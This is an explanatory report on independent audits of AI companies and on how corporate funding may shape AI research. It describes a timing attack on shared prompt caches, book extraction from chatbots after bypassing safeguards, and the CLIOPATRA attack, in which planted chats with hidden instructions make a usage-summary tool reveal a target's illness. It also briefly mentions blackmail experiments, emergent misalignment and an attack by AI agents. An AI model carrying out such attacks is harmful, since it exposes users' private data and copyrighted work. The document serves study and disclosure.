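Security researchers who find a vulnerability in a program usually tell its maker privately and allow time for a repair before they publish. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) describes how Buolamwini and Gebru followed a similar procedure. On 19 December 2017, they sent the three companies a version of the Gender Shades paper that named none of them. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies 52 days later, on 9 February 2018.

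IBM reacted fastest, releasing a new version of its system 66 days after the notice. Microsoft took 189 days and Megvii 190. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, said in MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems* that IBM had a new model that was "much more balanced" on Buolamwini's test.

Deborah Raji, an engineering student at the University of Toronto, interned at the Media Lab in the summer of 2018, according to U of T Engineering. On 21 August, she and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same photographs, which they had not given to any company. They added Amazon, which was selling its Rekognition service to police, and Kairos, a small face recognition company.

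| Company | In the 2018 audit | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

Raji and Buolamwini argue that publicly naming several rivals together put pressure on each to keep up with the others. The best evidence that the audit mattered is that IBM and Microsoft both cited it when they announced their new versions. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that the industry had not solved the problem on its own by August 2018. Both companies could have read the paper in February, and Kairos's founder had responded to it in public, yet their systems made about as many mistakes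 on darker women as those of the original three companies had in 2017.

But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point. The comparison also involves only five companies. Buolamwini and Gebru had picked the first three partly for their market share, so those companies may have had more money or more reason to fix their products even without the audit.

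The comparison can't separate the effect of publicity from that of private notice either, because the same three companies received both. IBM released its new version two weeks after the Times article. A company could hardly design, train and test a new model in that time, so IBM must have started before the article, either after the private notice or even earlier. Publicity is a more plausible cause for Microsoft and Megvii, which had another four months.

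A company could also have tuned its product to this kind of photograph, since the paper explained how to rebuild the test set. And classifying gender more accurately does not guarantee fair results in other tasks. In December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported on 189 face recognition algorithms. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, many of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces.

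### Amazon's objections and the later history of the products

Amazon disputed the follow-up the day after the press reported it. Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud business, called the research misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He argued that Raji and Buolamwini had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, and not facial recognition, which matches faces and is what the police use. He added that they had used a version from before Amazon's November 2018 update and had not stated a confidence threshold, the level of certainty below which a user ignores the software's answer. Amazon's own test on more than 12,000 images found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

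Some of this is fair. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, also criticised journalists for confusing the two functions. Error rates depend on the confidence threshold too. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women on its own version of the test, against the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini measured, because it counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. None of this explains why Microsoft's service, on the same photographs and under the same rules, made about a twentieth as many mistakes on darker women as Amazon's. Amazon published no error rates from its own test, which sorted people by ethnicity instead of skin type.

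Wood added that the researchers had not taken up Amazon's offers to collaborate and that AWS funds academic research through grants. The researchers had already found the problem without any tie to Amazon. Two months later, about 45 researchers from universities and companies signed an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition*.

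An IBM executive described a "very fruitful relationship" with Buolamwini that had informed a new database of a million faces, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019). IBM's attempt to fix one harm caused another, because it had taken the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr without asking the people in them. Microsoft publicly acknowledged in December 2018 that some uses of face recognition could produce biased decisions, and called for regulation.

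Buolamwini wanted more than equal error rates, because a more accurate system is also a better tool for surveillance. In May 2019 she testified to Congress and asked it to halt police adoption of the technology until there were rules for it. The companies moved in that direction in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. IBM left the general face recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until there was a federal law. Civil rights groups and politicians had cited *Gender Shades* for two years by then, but the protests were the more immediate cause. In 2022 Microsoft also announced that it would retire its gender classification feature. The companies had improved their accuracy within months, which made their products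 more valuable, but they took longer to give up customers and did so only under far more pressure.

### Recent reports to AI companies

Academics still test companies' systems uninvited. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a shortcut that AI providers use to save computing power. A provider may store part of the calculation for one prompt and reuse it for later prompts that begin with the same words, which makes the replies faster. If the provider reuses these calculations across customers, one customer can send a guess, time the reply and learn whether another recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

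The Stanford team tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. In each test, they timed 250 replies to prompts that should have benefited from the shortcut and 250 to random prompts that could not, then calculated how likely such a difference would be if the provider stored nothing. A test cost at most about $8 on the chat services. They detected the shortcut at eight providers, and seven of these, including OpenAI, shared stored calculations among all customers of at least one model. The leak was limited, since the team could not reconstruct anyone's whole prompt.

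Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, gave them 60 days to respond and published in February 2025. By then at least five providers had made changes, such as ending cache sharing between customers or correcting their documentation. OpenAI had fixed the fault in a model that turns text into numbers for search. The team does not list OpenAI as a funder, but one author had received gifts from Amazon, Google and Meta, and another had co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested. The team found no caching at Amazon, Google or Together, and says it used the same procedure for every provider.

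Companies do not always fix a problem after researchers report it. On 9 September 2025, another group, from Stanford and Yale, told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI that it could make their models reproduce long passages of copyrighted books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extracted 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced more than 70% of it without a bypass, though most of the other books the group tried yielded far less.

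Three of the four companies, all but xAI, acknowledged the report. When the 90-day notice period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its app by then, but companies routinely retire old models. Removing a memorised book from a model is much harder than changing how servers work to stop them sharing stored calculations, so the difference in response may have had little to do with how the companies heard of the problem.

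### What closer ties could have added

These cases weaken the claim that a company needs ties to researchers to hear of a risk early. Companies did not have to sponsor the researchers to be warned weeks or months before publication. Buolamwini and Gebru had run their tests by May 2017 and gave notice in December, so a company in regular contact with them, such as a sponsor, could have learned of the problem up to seven months sooner. Yet Microsoft, which employed Gebru, released its new version four months after IBM did. This is only weak evidence that the tie made no difference, because Microsoft's fix was far more thorough than IBM's and outsiders don't know when Microsoft's engineers first heard of the results.

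Publicity compares well with partnership as a way to get companies to act on findings. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii all changed their products within about six months of being notified. OpenAI took about seven months after its joint study with MIT to announce that it had added emotional reliance to its standard tests. But this comparison may overstate the effect of publicity, because successful audits become famous and nobody has counted the reports that companies ignored. *Gender Shades* also had unusual advantages, because anyone with an ordinary account could measure the fault without the company's usage records, and fixing it improved the product.

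Ties to a company could help researchers most in finding the cause of a fault. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the companies had trained their software on too few faces like those it misclassified, but they could not inspect the training data. Outside researchers had the same difficulty with emergent misalignment, because only OpenAI could look inside GPT-4o for the cause.

With access, researchers can also determine whether an attack would work on the real system. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, summarises how people use Claude by grouping similar conversations, so that staff need not read them one by one. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio and filled it with real chats from a public dataset and invented medical ones. They then planted chats designed to be grouped with a target's, with hidden instructions to reveal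 the target's illness in the summary. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the illness in up to 65% of cases.

Anthropic replied promptly when Annamalai and colleagues, one of whom works at its competitor Google, reported this attack. It commented on how feasible the attack would be, acknowledged the risk and described protections it was exploring, such as better filters for sensitive details. In August 2026 it began a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude usage through the tool, and reported that testers in an independent privacy audit had been unable to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider whether an outside researcher, or someone who knows one, could plant chats to expose a particular person. Anthropic could answer the objection by letting them try the attack on the live system with invented patients.

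## Whether company money changes what academics study and find

The Stanford audit of prompt caching found no caching at Amazon or Google, and one of its authors had received gifts from both companies. The gifts probably made no difference, but nobody can tell from a single study. Researchers have to compare many studies, and the right comparison depends on what they think the money changed.

| What money could change | Hypothetical example | Evidence that would show it |
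|---|---|---|
| Topics | Professors study jailbreaks, which companies pay for, instead of AI's effect on wages | Researchers change subject when they gain or lose company money |
| Results | Two teams test the same chatbot, and the one with company funding finds it safer | Across many studies of the same question, funded teams reach favourable results more often |
| Publication | A team finishes an unwelcome study and never releases it | Registered plans for which no paper ever appears, more often when a company paid |
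| Careers | Critics run out of money and leave the field | Long records of who gets company support and who is still publishing ten years later |

The funding effect is the statistical tendency of company-funded studies to produce results that favour the funder. A field could show no funding effect and still be badly distorted if nobody gets money to ask awkward questions.

Company money can also distort a field's findings without anyone being dishonest, by helping some researchers' careers more than others'. Suppose ten professors study whether a chatbot makes people lonely. Five run week-long experiments and usually find little effect, and five follow people for a year and find more. If a company funds the short experiments because it sincerely prefers them, those professors will hire more students and publish more papers. After a decade, most of the literature could report little harm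 even though nobody had changed their mind. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner described this process in 2017 and called it industrial selection.

### The Grey Hoodie Project

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) contains the best-known count of company ties in AI research. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists.

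Abdalla and Abdalla listed the 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched each professor's website and CV for three kinds of tie to any of 14 large technology companies: a grant or award, support during a doctorate or postdoctoral post, and employment, including internships and consulting. They counted a professor as working on AI ethics if he or she had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020. They recorded the answer as unknown when a professor had posted too little information.

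| Professors | Number | Grant or award, where known | Any financial tie, where known | Possible range for grants or awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) | 29–73% |
| AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) | 36–74% |
| AI ethics | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) | 39–71% |

The last column gives the range of possible results given the missing data. The lower figure applies if none of the professors whose funding is unknown had received a company grant, and the higher figure applies if all of them had. Abdalla and Abdalla's claim that a majority of AI ethics faculty look to these companies for money is true only of the 33 whose funding they could trace, and they counted professors who had received just a single award years earlier.

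The 97% figure includes even people whose only tie was a summer internship as a student. AI ethics professors were no more likely than AI professors in general to have had a grant or award, so the companies seem to have funded AI research broadly, without singling out the people who study its harms.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* measures professors' ties to large technology companies, not whether those ties bias their research. Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the conclusions of professors who had company money with those of professors who did not, so their percentages would be the same even if the money had changed nothing. They say they cannot prove that any company meant to influence research. Mohamed Abdalla had himself interned at Google, and part of his funding came from an institute that gets about a third of its money from industry. He therefore had a tie to a large technology company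 by his own definition, yet he co-wrote one of the best-known criticisms of such ties.

### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla base their argument on the history of cigarette companies. In 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the companies ran a full-page statement in more than 400 American newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protect public health. They also set up a research council, which by 1986 had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of this was good science, but most of it was unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The people who chose the projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals based on the premise that nicotine is addictive. They preferred research on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of all the universities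 and medical schools the council had supported.

On this account, large technology companies also began to fund ethics research as their reputations declined in the late 2010s, and they sponsored the main conferences. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent company affiliation. The exception featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

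Abdalla and Abdalla concede that their comparison of technology companies to tobacco companies is imperfect. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is harder to show that an algorithm has damaged a democracy than that cigarettes killed a smoker. Scientists could also study smokers without a cigarette company's permission, whereas much AI research is nearly impossible without access that only the developer can give. They say they chose the comparison partly because academics who read early drafts were defensive about their funding, and a "negative gut reaction" to tobacco made those readers think harder. The comparison may therefore be useful for teaching, but it isn't evidence that company money changes research.

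A bigger objection is that an AI company can often remove the danger from its product, which a cigarette company could not do. Microsoft corrected most of the errors that *Gender Shades* had exposed and then had a better product to sell, so it had a reason to want them found. The comparison with tobacco fits better where the harm comes from the product's success, for example if a chatbot harmed people by keeping them talking for hours or an agent put them out of work. In those cases, a company stands to lose far more than it gains from research that finds the harm.

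Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents that revealed why they had paid for research. No comparable collection exists for AI companies, so critics have to infer their motives from public behaviour.

### The funding effect in medicine

The best measurements of how company sponsorship affects results come from medicine. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies.

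A risk ratio is the share of sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of independent studies with it. If 60% of independent studies favoured a drug, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of sponsored studies did.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio, sponsored against other | 95% confidence interval | Papers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
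| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

The figure for harms is too uncertain to use, since its interval runs from far below 1 to far above it. The other figures are more informative. Sponsored studies were better than the rest at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received the real treatment, and no worse on the other standard checks for flaws. Cochrane concluded that the flaws these checks look for do not explain the bias.

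The cause therefore probably lies in decisions those tools don't examine. In its summary of the review, TranspariMED (2017), a campaign for open clinical trials, names how the question is framed and the selective reporting of favourable results. For example, a company might test its new painkiller against a weak dose of the old one. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, because companies drop unpromising drugs early and pay for large trials only of those they expect to work.

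Company-sponsored studies do not always report larger effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that animal experiments without company money found bigger benefits from these cholesterol drugs. Yet 18 of the 19 sponsored studies had favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 others. This difference could be due to chance, but it fits Cochrane's finding that sponsored authors interpret their results more generously.

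These ratios can't simply be applied to AI. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that researchers can measure the effect in medicine because most trial reports declare who paid, and because trials of the same treatment are often similar enough to combine. An equivalent for AI might need 50 tests of whether chatbots respond safely to suicidal users, some by company-funded teams and some by teams without company money, all using the same models and scoring. Nobody seems to have assembled such a set, and doing so would be difficult because companies replace their models so often.

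It is also less clear which results favour an AI company. A drug maker benefits from a study showing that its drug works, but an AI company that markets itself as careful may benefit from a paper showing that AI models are dangerous, especially if its competitors' models do worse.

A company that provides access to an AI system can influence the research question and the choice of comparison, just as a drug company can. Academics depend on AI companies for data and models as well as money. Meta's Nick Clegg presented the 2020 election studies as more reassuring than they were, which resembles the gap between results and conclusions in drug research. But the size of any funding effect in AI risk research is unknown.

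### What companies choose to study

Most of the evidence on AI concerns which topics researchers study. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with papers from six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to help classify them, identifying 1,178 as research on safety and reliability.

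Strauss and colleagues found that the companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than the universities did, 16% against 12%, after adjusting for how many authors each institution had on a paper. But the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly before release. Universities did most of the influential work on ethics and bias.

They then searched titles and abstracts for words related to the risks of AI systems already in use, such as misinformation, medical use, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' matched. These are shares of all the papers on generative AI, not just those on safety, so they don't show how much safety research addresses systems in use. Universities had published a little over twice as many papers as the companies overall, but about six times as many on medical uses and on misinformation.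 Only 16 university papers and 6 company papers covered behavioural risks, such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction or relationships between people and chatbots.

The keyword search could easily have missed studies of loneliness or dependence, since neither is among the behavioural keywords that the paper lists. The universities' 6% also suggests that commercial motives are only part of the explanation, since professors who wanted to study deployed systems often could not get the records. And because Strauss and colleagues sorted papers by the authors' employers, a professor with a Google grant counted as academic. Their study is therefore good evidence of what companies choose to work on, but only weak evidence of what they would fund others to do.

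Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, tried to explain such choices. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about better ways to train models on human judgements, and 19 were about interpretability. None was mainly about risks from several AI systems interacting, or about keeping a misaligned model under control.

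For each topic, Delaney and his co-authors asked whether research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Training on human judgements does well on these criteria because it makes a chatbot more helpful as well as safer. Building a small deceptive model to study does badly, because it could alarm the public and encourage regulation, and a company that can be shown to have known of a fault might be more likely to lose a negligence case.

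Delaney and colleagues expected three topics to progress slowly without outside money: deliberately misaligned models, risks from interacting systems, and AI that is safe by design. Companies have since taken up the first two. OpenAI made copies of GPT-4o misaligned to study emergent misalignment, and Google DeepMind helped launch the multi-agent fund. A funder that wants to support topics companies neglect therefore has to keep checking which topics those are.

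Neither study could count work that companies kept to themselves. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons companies withhold research. Some are good, such as not teaching criminals how to defeat a safeguard, others are commercial, and a few are mundane, such as not wanting to write a paper. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked instructions from 2020 for Google's researchers to "strike a positive tone" in their papers. An academic who writes a paper with a company's employees may have to accept such instructions too.

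### How far companies' choices spread

Company research has influence out of proportion to the number of papers companies publish. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) covers AI papers from all kinds of journals and conferences. Among those published since 2012, papers written only by company researchers had 83.6 citations on average, almost five times as many as papers written only at universities. There was no such gap in electrical engineering. Most of the gap in AI comes from the three most productive companies. Without them, the company average falls to 24.3, against about 17 for universities.

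Färber and Tampakis also matched the papers' keywords to branches of AI. About 7% of all keywords came from papers with company involvement, and the share was about the same for keywords on AI ethics, so companies neither favoured nor avoided that subject. They were most active in computer vision, language processing and machine learning, and mostly absent from older or more theoretical branches. This concentration supports the view that companies narrow the field as a whole.

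Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of almost 50,000 papers from ten AI conferences to see who had funded the work, regardless of the authors' employers. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% named a company as a funder and 51% named only public or nonprofit funders. The company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020 and then fell to 9% in 2022. Of the company-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none.

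Gnewuch and Ruas also found that company-funded papers cite one another slightly more than they cite other work. Companies may choose good researchers and popular subjects, so the citations do not prove that money bought influence. But a student who reads the most cited papers first will learn a disproportionate amount about what companies chose to fund. The true share of company-funded papers is probably higher than 10%, because authors do not acknowledge every gift.

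### Undisclosed ties

Research on social media shows how much acknowledgements can leave out. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. It looked for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from one of them, or written a paper with one of their employees. "Recently" meant within the three to five years covered by each journal's disclosure rules.

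The researchers found company ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could have learned of a tie from only 20% of them. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a company tie. About a third of the 80 academic editors also had at least one, as did 30% of the 82 reviewers whose names the journals had published, and none of these ties appeared in the papers. Editors with company ties sometimes handled papers by their own recent co-authors, but the researchers found no case of an independent editor doing so.

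Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a company tie. The estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who agreed to be named. It also defines ties broadly enough to include an academic who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher on an unrelated subject. But public records revealed only 14% of the years of company funding that the editors listed on their own CVs, so the search must have missed many authors' grants. Some of the team disclosed minor ties of their own, including a conference stay that Google paid for.

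Forgetfulness and differing ideas of what counts probably explain more of this than deceit does. In an earlier paper, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Bak-Coleman and other colleagues described several articles whose authors reported company funding and then declared no competing interests. They guessed that many researchers consider the money irrelevant to their work.

The 2026 study also has the best available evidence on careers. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a tie to a company, but a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Almost all of those who had published six or more papers about social media in these journals had ties. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would companies seeking out scientists who are already successful, and the data can't show whether the ties or the success came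 first.

The ties were most common in research on why people share false headlines and least common in research on how the platforms shape what spreads. Critics would predict this pattern, because companies would prefer research that faults their users to research that faults their products. But companies might also have selected researchers who were already interested in studying users, without changing anyone's views.

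AI conferences, where much AI risk research appears, can have weaker rules than these journals. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 58,687 papers from the conferences and journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for research on language processing. At least one author worked for a company on 27.65% of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. The association did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a short statement or a checkbox to the submission form. Readers can usually see an author's employer already, so this would help most if it also covered grants, credits and consulting.

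### How researchers describe the pressure

Interviews can reveal decisions that databases don't record. Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 academics from AI research networks in the United States, Britain and Australia for *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*. Some said they had adjusted their research plans to match companies' interests. Others described their existing work in terms companies would like, which might change their grant applications more than their research. Several worried that companies would lose interest in them.

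Much of the pressure on academics to work with companies came from universities and governments. Public funders wanted research with "impact", which in practice often meant a partnership with a company, and universities rewarded academics who arranged one. Public money therefore does not always protect researchers from company influence, and can push them towards it.

*Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain*, a small interview study of biomedical scientists at the University of Copenhagen, covers a related change outside AI. Danish research funding has become more competitive and more concentrated on certain people and topics, partly because private funding has grown. Such interviews are good for showing how researchers adapt, but they can't measure how common this is.

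Studies of company influence can't easily reach researchers who keep quiet or have left. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) argues that companies influence so many grants, datasets and jobs that computer scientists will hesitate to criticise them. This is plausible, but the paper describes incentives and gives no count of researchers who were silenced.

### The case for taking the money

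Defenders of company funding can point out that companies supported much of the best critical work on AI. OpenAI's credits helped Betley's team discover emergent misalignment. Anthropic paid for the blackmail experiments and for the study in which programmers learned less when they used AI. Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when *Gender Shades*, which she co-wrote, embarrassed Microsoft. Companies also have good reason to want faults found early, because a fault could lead to a lawsuit or lost customers.

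Refusing company money might also leave the research undone. Companies increasingly dominate computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers, according to *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, MIT IDE's summary of a *Science* article by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson. A professor who uses none of these company resources will have trouble studying the newest systems.

These are strong arguments for taking company money when no other support is available. They do not show that the money is harmless, because the examples are all published studies, and nobody can list the projects that professors never proposed. The arguments are also weaker for questions that don't need a company's help, such as whether AI is lowering graduates' wages, which an economist can study with government records.

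Company money may also do more harm when it replaces public money than when it adds to it. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Tania Babina and colleagues followed researchers at 22 American universities after sudden cuts to federal funding in their narrow fields. The researchers replaced some of the lost money with private funding. They published less and were less likely to start high-technology companies, but they produced more patents, and a larger share of those patents belonged to private firms. The lost papers tended to be the more basic and influential ones.

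Babina and colleagues' study of the cuts is better evidence of cause than a comparison of funded and unfunded professors, because the cuts did not depend on what any one researcher wanted to study. Its results conflict with the reassuring findings from University of California patent records. The study did not cover AI risk research, and patents are a poor measure of such research. But AI risk research depends on other people reading about a danger, so the loss of open, basic papers would matter greatly there.

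### Public and philanthropic money in 2026

According to Elephant in the Lab's *Corporate Influence as the Modern Thought Police of AI Research*, US federal funding for research and development fell from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.63% in 2022. The starting point exaggerates the decline somewhat, since 1964 was the height of the space race. Companies now pay for over 70% of American research and development.

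Governments can fund research that companies neglect. By 2024 ARIA, the British agency that later joined the multi-agent fund, had put £59 million into AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, more than twice the size of the whole Alignment Project. This was one of the topics that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect. But such programmes are vulnerable to policy changes, and the AI Security Institute has no second round of the Alignment Project planned for 2026. Some public schemes also rely on companies. The National AI Research Resource pilot in the United States used Microsoft's credits, and Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million government programme on fairness in AI.

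Philanthropy is the other main alternative. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, for The Next Web, that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, that grant is worth about as much as all 60 Alignment Project awards combined.

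Much more money may follow. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, for all causes. If 1% of that went to AI risk research, it would pay for about eleven Alignment Projects a year. Berger's projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how highly investors value those companies.

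Researchers funded by a foundation whose donors own Anthropic shares depend on the company, but less than researchers it funds directly. The foundation would lose money if a study it funded hurt the share price, though one paper is unlikely to do that. The company can't see the researchers' drafts or stop their payments. Donors can also sell listed shares and buy something else, which is harder to do with shares in a private company. The more practical danger is that donations may rise and fall with share prices. A laboratory that employs doctoral students for five years can't rely on such donations unless the donor sets the money aside in advance.

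New donors may also share the founders' and employees' ideas about which risks matter. Someone who became rich at an AI company may care deeply about losing control of advanced AI and much less about wages or copyright. Their donations could make researchers' conclusions more independent without much changing which topics they study.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, but researchers often don't disclose their ties. Fewer than half of the social media papers with company ties disclosed them, despite the journals' rules, and medical journals enforce their own rules poorly, according to the Cochrane review. The main benefit of disclosure is that it lets others measure bias, as they have in medicine, though it doesn't remove the bias.

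Journals and conferences could check declarations more easily if companies published the names of everyone they fund. Meta has named more than a thousand people on its research blog. DataEthics.eu's *Recommendations on How to Meet Soft Power*, written for Denmark, proposes that universities record all company money in the same way and that researchers disclose their funders in publication databases. Abdalla and Abdalla want every researcher to post a complete funding history online, which would have supplied most of the funding information missing from their study.

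Preregistration, which the 2020 election study used, makes it harder to hide an unwelcome analysis, but a company can still influence the question before anyone registers it. Evidence from medicine gives little reason to expect more from preregistration. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that, among 409 company-sponsored trials, results favoured the sponsor in 89% of those with a publicly available analysis plan and 88% of those without one. Publishing a plan is not quite the same as registering it in advance, and so many of the trials were favourable that a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

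The right to publish without the sponsor's consent protects a finished study, but researchers only have it if their contract grants it. The academics in the election study had this right and still worked with what Wagner called "independence by permission". The tobacco council's grantees published thousands of papers, but the council had already done the damage by choosing what to fund.

Pooled funds with arm's-length selection partly address that earlier stage. The same clinical trials offer some indirect support for mixing funders. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that companies funded alone, compared with 80% when other funders also contributed. But companies may share the cost of riskier trials and fund the safest ones alone, so the mix of funders may not have caused the difference.

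A pooled fund could use its own records to produce better evidence of how company money affects AI research. The Alignment Project shortlisted 41 proposals that it did not fund. If the AI Security Institute followed those teams and the funded ones for a few years, it could see how many of the 41 did the research anyway, how many turned to a company for support, and whether the teams that turned to a company changed their research question.
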